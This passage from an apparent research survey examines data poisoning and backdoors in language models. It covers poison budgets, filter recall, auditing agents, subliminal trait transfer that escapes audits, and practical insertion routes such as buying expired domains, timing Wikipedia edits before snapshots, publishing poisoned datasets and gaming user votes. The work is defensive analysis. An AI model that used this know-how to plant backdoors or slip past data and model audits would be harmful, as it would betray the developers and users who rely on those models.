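The measured rates of German answers were 0%, at most 4% and 72%. The model's internal activity also fits the explanation. After training on poison alone, the activity shifted slightly towards German for all prompts, and somewhat more for those containing the name Michael. After training on the mixture, it shifted strongly towards German for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

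The same formula can also give a nearly constant number of poisoned examples needed for an attack. With plenty of matching clean data, its last term almost vanishes, and v depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. To reach v = 75%, an attacker would need about 8,100 poisoned examples alongside 10,000 clean ones, 4,700 alongside 100,000, and 4,500 alongside a million. Homeopathic learning and the nearly constant numbers in Souly and colleagues' experiments may therefore reflect the same process with different amounts of contrasting clean data.

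Still, the formula fails in several cases. It gives 3% for any amount of poison without clean examples, but Gemma learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples alone, and with 200,000 it answered every triggered prompt in German. The formula also leaves out the optimizer and the batch size, and batch size made a large difference. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen never learned the backdoor in batches of 16, 32 or 64. In batches of 128, one of three runs reached 30%. In batches of 256, two runs reached 24% and the third reached 2%.

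This also counts against a simple account based on the number of poisoned training steps. Over ten passes through the data, about 4,800 steps contained poison with batches of 16 and about 2,800 with batches of 256, yet the attack did better with the larger batches. It may need poison in most batches, perhaps because clean updates in between erase such a faint signal. But this isn't a firm rule, since 1,500 poisoned examples still reached 42% to 62% with an average of one for every two batches.

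The number of poisoned examples still matters in these experiments. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones never planted the backdoor in Qwen, 500 gave 18% and 1,500 gave 70%. Repeating examples worked nearly as well as adding new ones. One pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples gave 84%, while ten passes over a tenth as many of each gave 72% to 77%.

Homeopathic learning may be uncommon when the poisoned examples openly show the behaviour the attacker wants. Clarke and colleagues didn't find it with risky financial advice. There, 200 poisoned examples with a trigger and no clean data were enough to make at least 44% of triggered answers misaligned. In most of the backdoor attacks on instruction data, the poisoned examples also state the harmful answer explicitly.

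### General damage depends on the share

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage follows the poisoned share. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. They measured damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and found that

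damage ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are fitted constants. One of the two kinds of poison they tested was language switching, so the poison resembled that in the German backdoor experiments even though the measure of harm was different.

Standard theory predicts a = 2, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. In this theory, a small share ε of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. A well-trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is nearly zero, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the share a hundredfold would then cut the damage ten-thousandfold.

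Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare examples that carry a lot of information. They built a simplified regression model that limits the influence of extreme values and in which each example teaches one of many features. Clean examples of a feature dilute the poison if there are plenty of them, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm just a few. The total damage depends on how many features the poison reaches. For one setting of the model, damage scales with the poisoned share raised to the power of 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce, so a hundredfold smaller share would reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case and only tenfold in the second.

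Their argument that this model applies to real language models depends on assumptions they haven't yet confirmed. However, a backdoor trigger resembles an extreme case of a feature with little clean data. If the trigger appears in no clean examples, no clean data dilutes the poison attached to it, even when the poison is far too small a share of the whole dataset to affect the model's general quality.

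## Inspecting small and large data sets for poison

A backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples in a small data set as in a large one, so a reviewer should come across a poisoned example sooner in the small set. This only helps if the reviewer can tell that the example is poisoned, and in several experiments filters and language models could not identify poisoned examples.

### The chance of meeting a poisoned example

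If a fraction s of a data set is poisoned and a reviewer reads n examples at random, the chance of meeting at least one poisoned example is about

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The table applies this to attacks from earlier experiments. Seventy poisoned examples is the middle of the range that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten is the number used in *PoisonForge*, and 638 flipped pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8% with DPO. The pretraining row uses the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor and assumes 260 billion tokens of text in documents of about 1,000 tokens. The last column shows how many clean examples a filter would flag if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them.

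| Data set | Poisoned examples | Chance of meeting one in 50 | Examples to read for a 95% chance | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | 70 | 97% | 41 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,010 examples | 10 | 39% | 300 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 70 | 3% | 4,300 | 100 |
| Preference data, 42,537 pairs | 638 | 53% | 200 | 42 |
| Pretraining, 260 million documents | 250 | 0.005% | 3.1 million | 260,000 |

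Someone who read 1,000 of the pretraining documents would have only a 0.1% chance of coming across a poisoned one. At a minute per example, a reader would need less than an hour to have a 95% chance of coming across one in the smallest set, about nine working days in the set of 100,000, and about 26 working years in the pretraining data.

This advantage shrinks when an attack uses very few poisoned examples. A reviewer who read 50 examples from the *PoisonForge* set would probably miss all ten poisoned ones, but the set is small enough for one person to read in full.

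Software can scan every example, so its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a filter catches all the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean data. Then 70 of the 71 flagged examples in the set of 1,000 are poisoned, compared with 70 of 170 in the set of 100,000 and only about one in a thousand in the pretraining data. The false alarms matter little if the developer deletes whatever the filter flags, since losing 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is trivial. But to find out whether an attack took place, someone would have to check 260,000 documents.

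### The recall a filter needs

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches. If an attacker inserts b poisoned examples and the filter has recall r, then b × (1 − r) survive. To leave no more than T survivors, the filter needs

r ≥ 1 − T / b

In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed. With T = 100, the recall needed depends on how many documents the attacker inserted:

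- For 250 documents, it is 60%.
- For 2,500, it is 96%.
- For 25,000, it is 99.6%.

A filter that removes a fraction r of the poisoned examples (its recall) multiplies the number an attacker must insert by 1 / (1 − r), which is ten at 90% recall and a hundred at 99%. Even a mediocre filter therefore stops an attacker who inserts only as many as the attack needs without a filter. In their study of agent backdoors, Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because attacks need so few poisoned examples, but that holds only if the attacker inserts far more than that number.

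An attacker can exceed the budget by more in a large data set than in a small one. In pretraining, 25,000 poisoned documents are only 0.01% of 260 million. In a fine-tuning set with 930 clean examples, ten times the budget of 70 would be 700 poisoned examples, or over 40% of the set. This makes it harder for an attacker to overwhelm a filter when the set is small.

The agent experiments suggest that a filter with imperfect recall can still help a great deal. With the rare-string trigger, 90% recall would have cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 50,000, and the attack's success rate over 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. Raising recall to 99.5% would not have lowered the success rate measurably further. A developer needs near-perfect recall if even rare successes are unacceptable, as may be the case for an agent with many users. Against the stronger file-path trigger,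 90% recall might achieve much less.

This arithmetic treats the surviving examples as a random sample of the poison, but real filters may remove the crudest examples and leave the most effective ones. One attacker's examples also tend to resemble each other, so a filter could catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that averages 90% recall across ten attacks might catch every example from nine and none from the tenth.

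### Filters based on loss and word counts

Wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss, because the model assigns a low probability to the wrong label. Wan and colleagues used this to look for the poison in their "James Bond" attack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over data with 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, then ranked every training example by its loss. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, roughly 320, eliminated half the poison. About five in six of the removed examples were clean.

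After retraining on the remaining data, the model got 35.2% of the triggered texts wrong, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Validation accuracy fell by 3.0%. Filtering with 50% recall therefore weakened this attack considerably but did not stop it.

The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss. Before the model had trained on the data, they would have had to remove 22.4% of the set to catch half the poison. After six passes, they would have had to remove 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had learned the poison by then. A developer who does not know whether the data contain poison has no obvious way to choose when to measure the loss.

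Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, searched for the trigger instead of the poisoned examples. They fine-tuned a model with 80 million parameters to label film reviews as positive or negative, using a training set of 6,920 reviews. They gave each word in the data a score:

score = log( frequency in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews )

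They then inserted the highest-scoring words into negative reviews to see which ones made the model answer "positive".

The first attack added the trigger to 181 positive reviews and left the labels correct. The trigger had the highest score of any word, and inserting it changed the answer on 91% of negative reviews. Inserting genuinely positive words changed fewer answers, 54% for "powerful" and 47% for "terrific".

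With wrong labels, about 17 poisoned reviews were enough for an attack success rate above 95%. The trigger then ranked only 639th, so a defender would have to test hundreds of candidate words to find it. Counting words works less well against attacks that need fewer examples because the trigger appears less often. A person might notice the wrong labels more easily, but a sample of 50 reviews would include a poisoned one only about 12% of the time.

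Counting words also works only if the trigger is a word or phrase. It would not reveal an attack like the one in *PoisonForge*, where any request for a poem sets off the behaviour.

In preference data, a label that looks wrong is weak evidence of poison because people often disagree about which answer is better. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model did not match the human label on about 27% of test pairs. At that rate, a filter that flagged every mismatch would flag about 11,000 clean pairs in a set of 42,537. Some pairs with flipped labels would not look suspicious, such as the one about Covid-19 vaccines that Sanderson and colleagues printed.

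### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every example in a fine-tuning set, so sampling isn't needed, but it may not recognise the poisoned ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on an attack in which a contributor to a shared data set makes the model trained on it leak other contributors' questions. The set had 5,040 clean mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones, which looked like ordinary questions with harmless answers.

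A language model checked each example against criteria such as relevance, safety and respect for privacy. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Poison made up 1.9% of the set, so flagging examples at random would have worked about as well.

Software that flags unusual text did better in one case. The researchers ran three such detectors on the questions, the answers and both together. The best combination, run only on answers, caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of what it flagged was poisoned. The same detector caught nothing when run on the questions, and five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the data because they knew roughly how much was poisoned, which a real developer would have to guess.

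Even the best result would probably not have stopped the attack, because catching 39 of 100 poisoned examples leaves 61. In the same study, 50 were enough to make one model reproduce training questions almost word for word 3.7 times as often as it did without poison. A filter would have to catch more than half of the 100, and possibly far more, since the researchers did not test smaller amounts of poison.

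### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Reviewers can also fail because no single example contains anything to recognise. This happens in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered. In *Homeopathic Learning*, this effect let lists of numbers plant a German backdoor. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and fine-tune a "student" model on lists of numbers that the teacher has continued. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. More harmful traits, including misalignment, can spread in the same way.

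Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives a reason to expect this. When teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, points out that the step may be at right angles to the teacher's direction, so the theorem does not determine how much of a trait will transfer.

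Subliminal learning is fragile in practice. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite two studies in which it disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. It is most reliable when both models come from the same base model, and some models hardly show it. It also takes a lot of data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used 10,000 examples per data set, and in *Homeopathic Learning* 400 poisoned lists never planted the backdoor in Qwen. The effect is therefore better evidence about the limits of reviewing data than about how few poisoned examples an attack needs.

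Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested whether anyone could recover the hidden trait from the data. They searched for the system prompt s that makes the original model most likely to produce the data, by minimising

average of −log p(answer | question, s)

In theory, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest value, because any other prompt would produce a different distribution of answers. For the lists of numbers, the average was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.523 with no prompt.

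They first fit a string of 128 numerical vectors in place of the system prompt. They then ask the model to put those vectors into words, and they keep the sentences that lower the average. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For comparison, they showed another language model examples from the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, and asked it to propose better prompts. It never named the animal in 20 runs. In one case it proposed a prompt for a strict solver of number puzzles, which fairly describes how the examples look to a reader.

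The trait was therefore present in the data as a slight statistical tendency across thousands of examples. The method also worked when the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. In some cases it found the trait in data that had not affected the student, and the trait transferred after the researchers changed the training procedure. So data can be unsafe even if fine-tuning a trial model on them has no visible effect. Homeopathic learning raises the same problem, since a trial without the developer's clean data could miss the backdoor.

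Other researchers have looked for hidden traits in the changes that training makes to a model. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately on several data sets from the same teacher. Each data set teaches a different task, but the teacher's trait should affect all of them in much the same way. Their estimate of the trait's direction among the model's parameters is

S⁻¹ × (average change in the parameters)

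where S measures how much the changes vary between data sets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the data sets disagree, leaving mainly what they share. When the researchers exaggerated the change in this direction, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers about other subjects, so they did not need to know the trait in advance. The method needs several data sets from one teacher, however, and it always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find.

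Data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it, might eventually help too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) biased a teacher model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, and found that the gradients of the data the teacher produced correlated with that vector. This is promising but not yet a working test, because an auditor who has only the data would not have the teacher's vector for comparison.

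Madl's experiments show that a trait can transfer from teacher to student even when audits find nothing. In a small network built for the purpose, the direction of the student's first update predicted how much of the trait would transfer, with a correlation of about 0.95, but the same check was unreliable in language models. Madl also removed a company's name from everything the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average, because tokens with similar representations carried the preference. Editing the model's output layer could remove this effect. When the trait was sycophancy, about 63% of the teacher's effect transferred, and none of the four audits detected it.

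### Reading the data or testing the model

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have both the customer's data and the resulting model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compared how useful each is for detecting attacks. They fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's service with eight attacks and five harmless data sets. The attacks passed the service's existing checks. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then examined each model 20 times with various tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

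The table shows the share of attacks the agent detected when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models:

| What the agent could do | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
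| Read examples and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read, question and adapt the test to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, and run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The 1% column is unreliable because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. A few high scores for harmless models could account for the drop to 4.2%. The 5% column is steadier, and in both columns reading the data was the most useful single tool.

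Reading the data and testing the model work better together than either does alone. Questioning the model without reading the data achieved little because many of the attacks showed up only in response to a trigger, a certain system prompt or a cipher. The agent could find these in the training examples and use them to test the model. In one case, it learned a cipher from three examples and used it to get a harmful answer.

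One data set was 99% harmless, and the agent usually missed the harmful 1% when it looked at a few examples. This is expected, because audits lasted around 20 turns and each look showed one example, so even an agent that spent every turn reading would have seen a harmful one only about 18% of the time. The harmful examples were recognisable, so the agent did detect the attack when other instances of a language model summarised the whole data set for it.

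Subliminal data remained a problem, with the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did catch it, this was often because the agent wrongly suspected that the repeated request to give only numbers was a jailbreak, tried the phrase on the model and, by luck, got harmful answers.

Pooling several audits reduced false alarms. When a second agent reviewed the reports of ten auditors that could read data and question the models, it detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm. A single auditor with the same tools detected 5.6%. Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, so current auditors may do better on all of these measures.

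A false alarm rate of 1% could still be too high for a busy service. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are attacks. At the best detection rate in the table, the service would catch 56 of them but also flag 999 jobs that were not attacks, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. Some of the others would still be worth flagging, because ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

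An auditor without the training data has to find the behaviour from the model alone. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested a way to do this for attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, where a type of task takes the place of a trigger. Their method has two steps:

- It compares the model before and after fine-tuning on 141 kinds of task, and picks the three on which the probabilities of the next token changed most.
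- It collects 90 answers to each of those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers but in none of the old model's.

The researchers trained 108 Llama models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. In 53 of the models, the attack succeeded in at least 60% of answers, and the method identified the right task in 45 of those. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Detection gets easier as the number of poisoned examples grows. When the researchers supplied the right task, the second step detected 15 of 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 25 of 36 with 50, probably because more poisoned examples produce stronger attacks, which are easier to see in the answers. The method mostly misses weak attacks, which is less of a problem than missing strong ones.

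Searching more widely produced more false alarms, as it does with data. When the researchers checked all 141 tasks for repeated phrases instead of the top three, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method also missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models when the right task wasn't on the list.

More varied training data made the poisoned task harder to find. In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept 30 poisoned examples but drew the clean data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The attacks mostly still worked, but the method reported the right task for at most two of 12 poisoned models, down from eight. This was because ordinary training had changed the model's behaviour on many other tasks. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three raised the number back to eight, but generating the answers took about three times as much computation.

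## Who can insert data at each stage of real training

Besides writing the poisoned examples, an attacker has to get them into the training set, which takes money, time or a position of trust. Roughly,

cost ≈ F + c × b / p

where F is the cost of gaining access, c is the cost of each attempt to insert an example, b is the poison budget and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For someone who posts on the web, F is close to zero but p may be tiny. For an employee who prepares fine-tuning data, p is close to 1, but F includes getting the job and the risk of losing it. An attack that needs 50 examples can therefore cost more than one that needs 5,000.

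| Stage | Who supplies the data | Who could insert poison | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | website owners and people who post on their sites | almost anyone | automatic filters, removal of duplicates |
| Instruction tuning | contractors, public data sets, other models | a contractor, or whoever publishes a shared set | filters, some human review |
| Preference data | paid raters, users, other models | a rater or a user | filters, though honest raters often disagree too |
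| Task-specific fine-tuning | the customer | the customer, its staff, or people whose text it collects | the customer's review, the provider's automatic checks |

### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured what it would cost to control part of ten large data sets, most of them collections of images with captions. Publishers of such collections usually release only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the set later, but the buyer can't change the captions.

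At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of each data set for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. The price per image is this low because a single domain can host many images.

The attack affects only people who download the data after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each data set and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

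They also tested whether so few images would matter. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they swapped 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified six of ten chosen pictures, and a safety filter built on it rejected nine of ten harmless ones.

The $60 price does not apply to text. Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, stores the text itself, so an attacker who buys a domain can't change the copies already in the archive. They would have to wait for the next crawl and then get past the filters.

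Data set publishers have partly closed this route. Six now release a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

The hash check is optional because it also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older data set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matching images would lose about two thirds of the data. Three large data sets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

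### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia, which the site made twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely enter a training set. But an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it minutes later.

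The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker would need to edit the article shortly before then, because volunteers might undo an earlier edit and a later one would miss the snapshot. The researchers used their prediction error and the time volunteers had taken to undo past edits to estimate that, with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot.

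By that estimate, placing 250 poisoned articles would take about 3,850 edits within the day or so that a snapshot takes. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts, so the researchers don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker who wants only 250 articles could edit the same ones repeatedly or choose articles that few volunteers watch.

Wikipedias in smaller languages tend to be easier targets. Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias in the analysis, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, partly because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict. Vulnerability estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

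Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that poisoning 0.1% of pretraining data is realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of Dolma, the text collection used to train the first OLMo models, so they calculated that an attacker could control up to about 0.27% of it through Wikipedia alone. The calculation treats a share of articles as a share of tokens and ignores the rate limits and bans.

The figure is also out of date. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the newer version of the collection. Taking 6.5% of that gives about 44 documents per million, or 44,000 in a data set of a billion documents. That is far more than the gibberish backdoor needed, but probably too few for Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor with its rare-string trigger.

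Developers may also filter trusted sources less and train on them more. Zhang and colleagues note that OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic content, and that developers often repeat Wikipedia text in training.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single, quickly reverted edit. Holding each snapshot for a day to apply volunteers' corrections would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from about 50% to 90%. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem, and Wikimedia Foundation staff acknowledged it, but the study doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

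Neither defence would help with the rest of the web, where no group of volunteers reviews changes and no trusted earlier copy exists. An attacker can publish new pages or comment on other people's. Few pages accept comments. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, an attacker who tried only pages that do would need roughly 6,300 attempts to place 250 comments.

### Contractors and shared instruction sets

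A contractor who writes a few hundred answers for a developer could insert 100 poisoned examples, the number that gave Llama a jailbreak backdoor. But the developer knows who the contractor is and may keep a record of who wrote each answer. The contractor risks being identified if anyone finds the poison, while someone who posts on the web can stay anonymous.

An attacker can avoid this problem by publishing a poisoned data set. Developers reuse public instruction sets, so a single poisoned set can reach many of them. The difficulty is getting developers to use it, which is why the attackers in Wu and colleagues' study offer data that raises benchmark scores.

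Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from someone else. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned data sets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Such an agent can already execute commands on its user's computer, so a backdoor can do harm without a person acting on a bad answer.

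An attacker may be able to poison an agent's training data without direct access to it. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" model doing similar tasks. If the attacker has tampered with the teacher's environment, for example by planting a malicious web page, the recordings may include harmful actions. A check on who supplied the data would not reveal the problem, because the recordings came from the developer's own trusted model.

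The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* needed about 1,000 poisoned examples. Placing that many one at a time would be hard, but someone who publishes a whole data set could easily include them. Other people can inspect a public data set, though, and a single discovery could warn all its users.

### Tampered checkpoints

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. If the attacker controls that checkpoint, the number of poisoned examples no longer matters. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining and that the agent runs the attacker's command when it encounters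 the trigger.

Retraining the model can also be cheap. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. That amount is part of F in the formula at the start of this section. It excludes the cost of persuading people to download the altered model instead of the original, which may be larger.

Downloaded models are commonly scanned for malware, meaning harmful code hidden in the model's files. These scans may not detect a poisoned model, because its harmful behaviour comes from its parameters. Microsoft scans high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, for malware and treats poisoning as a separate risk. Its researchers found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits Lazarus leaves behind, so inspection can work if someone carries it out. A backdoor from ordinary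 training on poisoned data changes many parameters slightly and might be harder to spot this way.

### Raters and users

Rando and Tramèr's attack used about 2,130 poisoned pairs, which made up 5% of the data. A paid rater spending a minute on each pair could produce that many in about a week, but could not carry out the attack alone on a project with more than 20 raters doing equal amounts of work.

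Ordinary users have less control, since they can't write the model's answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can still poison a model with only prompts and votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their simulated user got the model to make a false claim in some of its replies, then upvoted those replies. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained 7-billion-parameter open models on the mix, mainly using KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

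In one test, an attacker limited to votes poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples to make the model claim that an imaginary animal exists. The model chose this false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterward, or 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker cared about. When the researchers removed the limit and put the false answers directly into the training data, the figure was 97%.

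More clean feedback did little to dilute the attack because it was about other subjects. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoned examples and 73% of the time with 100 of them among 10,000 clean ones.

In a separate test, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time when prompted this way. At that rate, an attacker would need about 230 conversations to get 100 such replies, which would take under four hours at one conversation a minute. This assumes the provider trains on every rated conversation. If it trained on only one in a hundred, the attacker would need about 23,000 conversations, and the provider might notice so many similar requests from one account.

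The attack was much weaker when the model had to write an answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave a false answer only 16% of the time. As in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment, the model learned to prefer a statement much more easily than it learned to say it.

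Insecure code was an exception. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact.

They also repeated the imaginary-animal test with DPO and describe the results as comparable. But the reported effects were only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, far below the 51% to 65% with KTO, so the choice of training method may matter a good deal.

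Whether this route exists depends on the developer. Hillel and colleagues write that providers often use feedback from both ordinary users and paid raters, but they did not test a commercial system, which might have defences they could not see. In Olmo 3, other language models write most of the answers in the preference data, so user votes would not let an attacker insert data.

### Customers' own files

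A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service chooses every example. An attacker who signs up as a customer pays only the normal fee for this access. The only obstacle is the provider's screening, which all the attacks in Egler and colleagues' study passed.

A customer that poisons its own fine-tuning data mainly threatens the provider and the public, because the customer already knows what the model will do. Poisoning a customer's data without its knowledge is harder. The attacker might work for the customer, supply a data set the customer buys, or write text the customer later collects.

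An outsider has only partial control over training data that pairs their submissions with staff decisions. If an insurance company trains a model on past claims and its staff's decisions, a claimant can put a trigger in a claim but can't choose the decision. The claimant could still put the trigger in claims that staff are likely to approve, hoping the model will link it with approval.

An attacker who controls only half of each example would probably need many more examples, perhaps several times as many, because correctly labelled poison was much less effective than wrongly labelled poison in Wan and colleagues' attack. So b in the cost formula also depends on how much of each example the attacker controls.

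### Demonstrations and real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned data through expired domains. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the first, the only domain they found with visibly changed images had a new owner who was showing advertisements. In the second, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They also knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set by any other route.

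That is weak evidence about language models today. The search covered one method and two collections of images, so it couldn't have found poisoned text or anything that happened later. The lack of a reported attack is also less reassuring for backdoors than for most security problems, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

Paxton-Fear's attack and the attacks through user feedback and edited neurons are demonstrations. They show that an attack can work under the researchers' conditions, but not that anyone has used it against a product. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic to illustrate a risk of learning from user feedback. This is the closest they come to citing a real incident, but OpenAI did not attribute the change to an attacker.

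An outsider would struggle to confirm a real case of poisoning. They would need access to the training data to find the poisoned examples, and ideally a second model trained without them for comparison. Odd behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a chatbot that repeats a propagandist's claim may have found it in a web search rather than learned it from poisoned training data.

### Which route is more realistic

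Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining is the more practical target because anyone can publish on the web and nobody can check trillions of tokens, whereas companies often check and curate the data for later stages. They accept that direct access to later stages allows stronger attacks, but doubt that an attacker would usually have it.

The argument that attackers can realistically poison fine-tuning depends on developers freely reusing each other's data sets and checkpoints. An attacker who publishes a poisoned data set controls every example in it, and the examples don't have to get through a web crawl. Fewer training stages follow fine-tuning, so the poisoned behaviour has less chance to fade. Some instruction sets are now so large that they may also be less carefully curated than Zhang and colleagues suppose.

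Both arguments can be right about different victims. If a large developer produces its own fine-tuning data and starts from its own base model, outsiders have little access to its training data except through the web. An attacker using that route has to plant a behaviour that survives all the later training. A small company that downloads a model and a public data set can be attacked by whoever made them, and it may lack both the staff and the tools to check them.

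An anonymous outsider could reach a late stage of training through user feedback without access to the data set itself, because a developer may keep its preference data private and still let millions of strangers contribute to it. In a small open model, 200 votes were enough to make it generate insecure code, so this route could take less effort than trying to plant the same behaviour through web data.
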